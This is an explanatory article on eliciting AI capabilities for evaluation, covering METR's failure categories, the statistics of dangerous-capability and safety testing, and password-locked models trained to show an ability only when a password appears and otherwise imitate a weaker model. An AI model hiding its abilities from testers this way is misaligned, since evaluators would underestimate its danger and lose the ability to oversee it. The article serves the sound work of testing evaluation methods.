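The pattern of failure can be more informative than the number of failures. Branwen tested whether GPT-3 could learn from examples to tell if a string of 0s and 1s had an odd number of 1s. The probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers stayed almost exactly equal however many examples he added. If the model had been starting to learn the rule, they should have shifted somewhat. This is good evidence that GPT-3 couldn't do the task when it had to answer immediately, but not that it would fail if it could write out a running count.

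METR (2024) sorts failures in a similar way in its *Guidelines for Capabilities Elicitation*. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, whether by prompting, tools or training. METR distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples are a refusal, or a faulty program that cuts off the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
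- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but checking less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

When a model fails because of its habits rather than a lack of ability, an attentive person without special knowledge of the task should be able to spot and correct the failure. Such failures also tend to recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is. Mistakes that go in different directions are more likely to come from a real lack of ability.

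The tester first tries to fix the model's failures on a set of practice tasks, then moves to separate test tasks. If a failure on the test tasks is spurious, METR lets the tester repair it and continue, run the task again, or count the run as a success. The tester must still count real failures that remain after a good-faith effort on the practice tasks. METR called its advice reasoned guesses and acknowledged that it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

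### Testing for dangerous abilities

Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, refuses or crashes in 15, and makes real mistakes in 25. METR's procedure would count the 15 as successes, giving 75 percent. That is a sensible estimate of what a determined person could get out of the model, but it would be a strange measure of reliability, because an ordinary customer would get 60 percent.

A safety tester needs the higher estimate because someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying and may need only one success. Suppose a tester's best prompt produces a working attack in 0.1 percent of runs, and an attacker later finds a prompt that works in 5 percent of runs. In 100 runs, the tester has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one success, while the attacker has about a 99 percent chance. The attacker still has to recognize which attempt worked, which is easy for a computer break-in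 but may be much harder for a laboratory procedure.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. The institute treats careful prompts and access to outside tools as ways to reach that limit, and says good elicitation helps testers avoid underestimating models.

Testers may not have time to find the limit of a model's abilities. When METR examined OpenAI's o1 models, it couldn't confidently say what the models were unable to do. Small changes to the program around them raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

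Testers can also overestimate a model's ability. METR considers some success on very hard tasks a warning sign, since a lucky guess may be enough to earn a good score. It also advises testers to investigate large differences between runs. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 averages 3.3, but the two high scores could come from a real ability that poor elicitation usually hides, an ambiguous task, or luck.

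A claim that a model behaves safely covers every run, so the measured gaps between occasional and consistent success matter here too. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 runs. It would pass a test of 1,000 runs 99 percent of the time but would still cause harm about ten times in a million uses. Tests also have to cover the prompts people will really use, including hostile ones.

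### Abilities hidden behind a password

A tester who finds no dangerous ability needs to know whether the testing method could have found one. Researchers can check this by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether the method finds it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues introduced language models trained to perform well on a task only if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

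Someone who tested a password-locked model with ordinary prompts would have seen its weak performance and underestimated the model's ability. Further training often restored the ability without the password, and a few high-quality demonstrations of the task could be enough. Training was less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a problem for abilities that exceed what people can demonstrate.

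A later paper, *The Elicitation Game*, introduced another way to train models with hidden abilities so that researchers could compare elicitation methods. It also notes that people have found unexpected abilities in ordinary models, sometimes long after release. METR suggests checking an evaluation by trying it on a password-locked model. If the evaluation rates that model as weak, it could also underrate a model whose abilities nobody knows.

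Locked models are artificial, so an ability that ordinary training leaves hard to reach might respond differently. It can also be unclear whether training revealed an ability or taught a new one. Kambhampati argues that training a model on solved planning problems only turns planning into recall. Researchers know that a locked model had the ability before this training, but they don't know that about an ordinary model. The more examples an ordinary model needs, the more likely it is that the training taught the skill.

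Whether a model already had an ability or can learn it from a few examples may not matter much for assessing risk. METR's guidelines cover the possibility that someone will steal a model, or download one that its developer has released, and train it further. In that case, the two kinds of ability are about equally dangerous.
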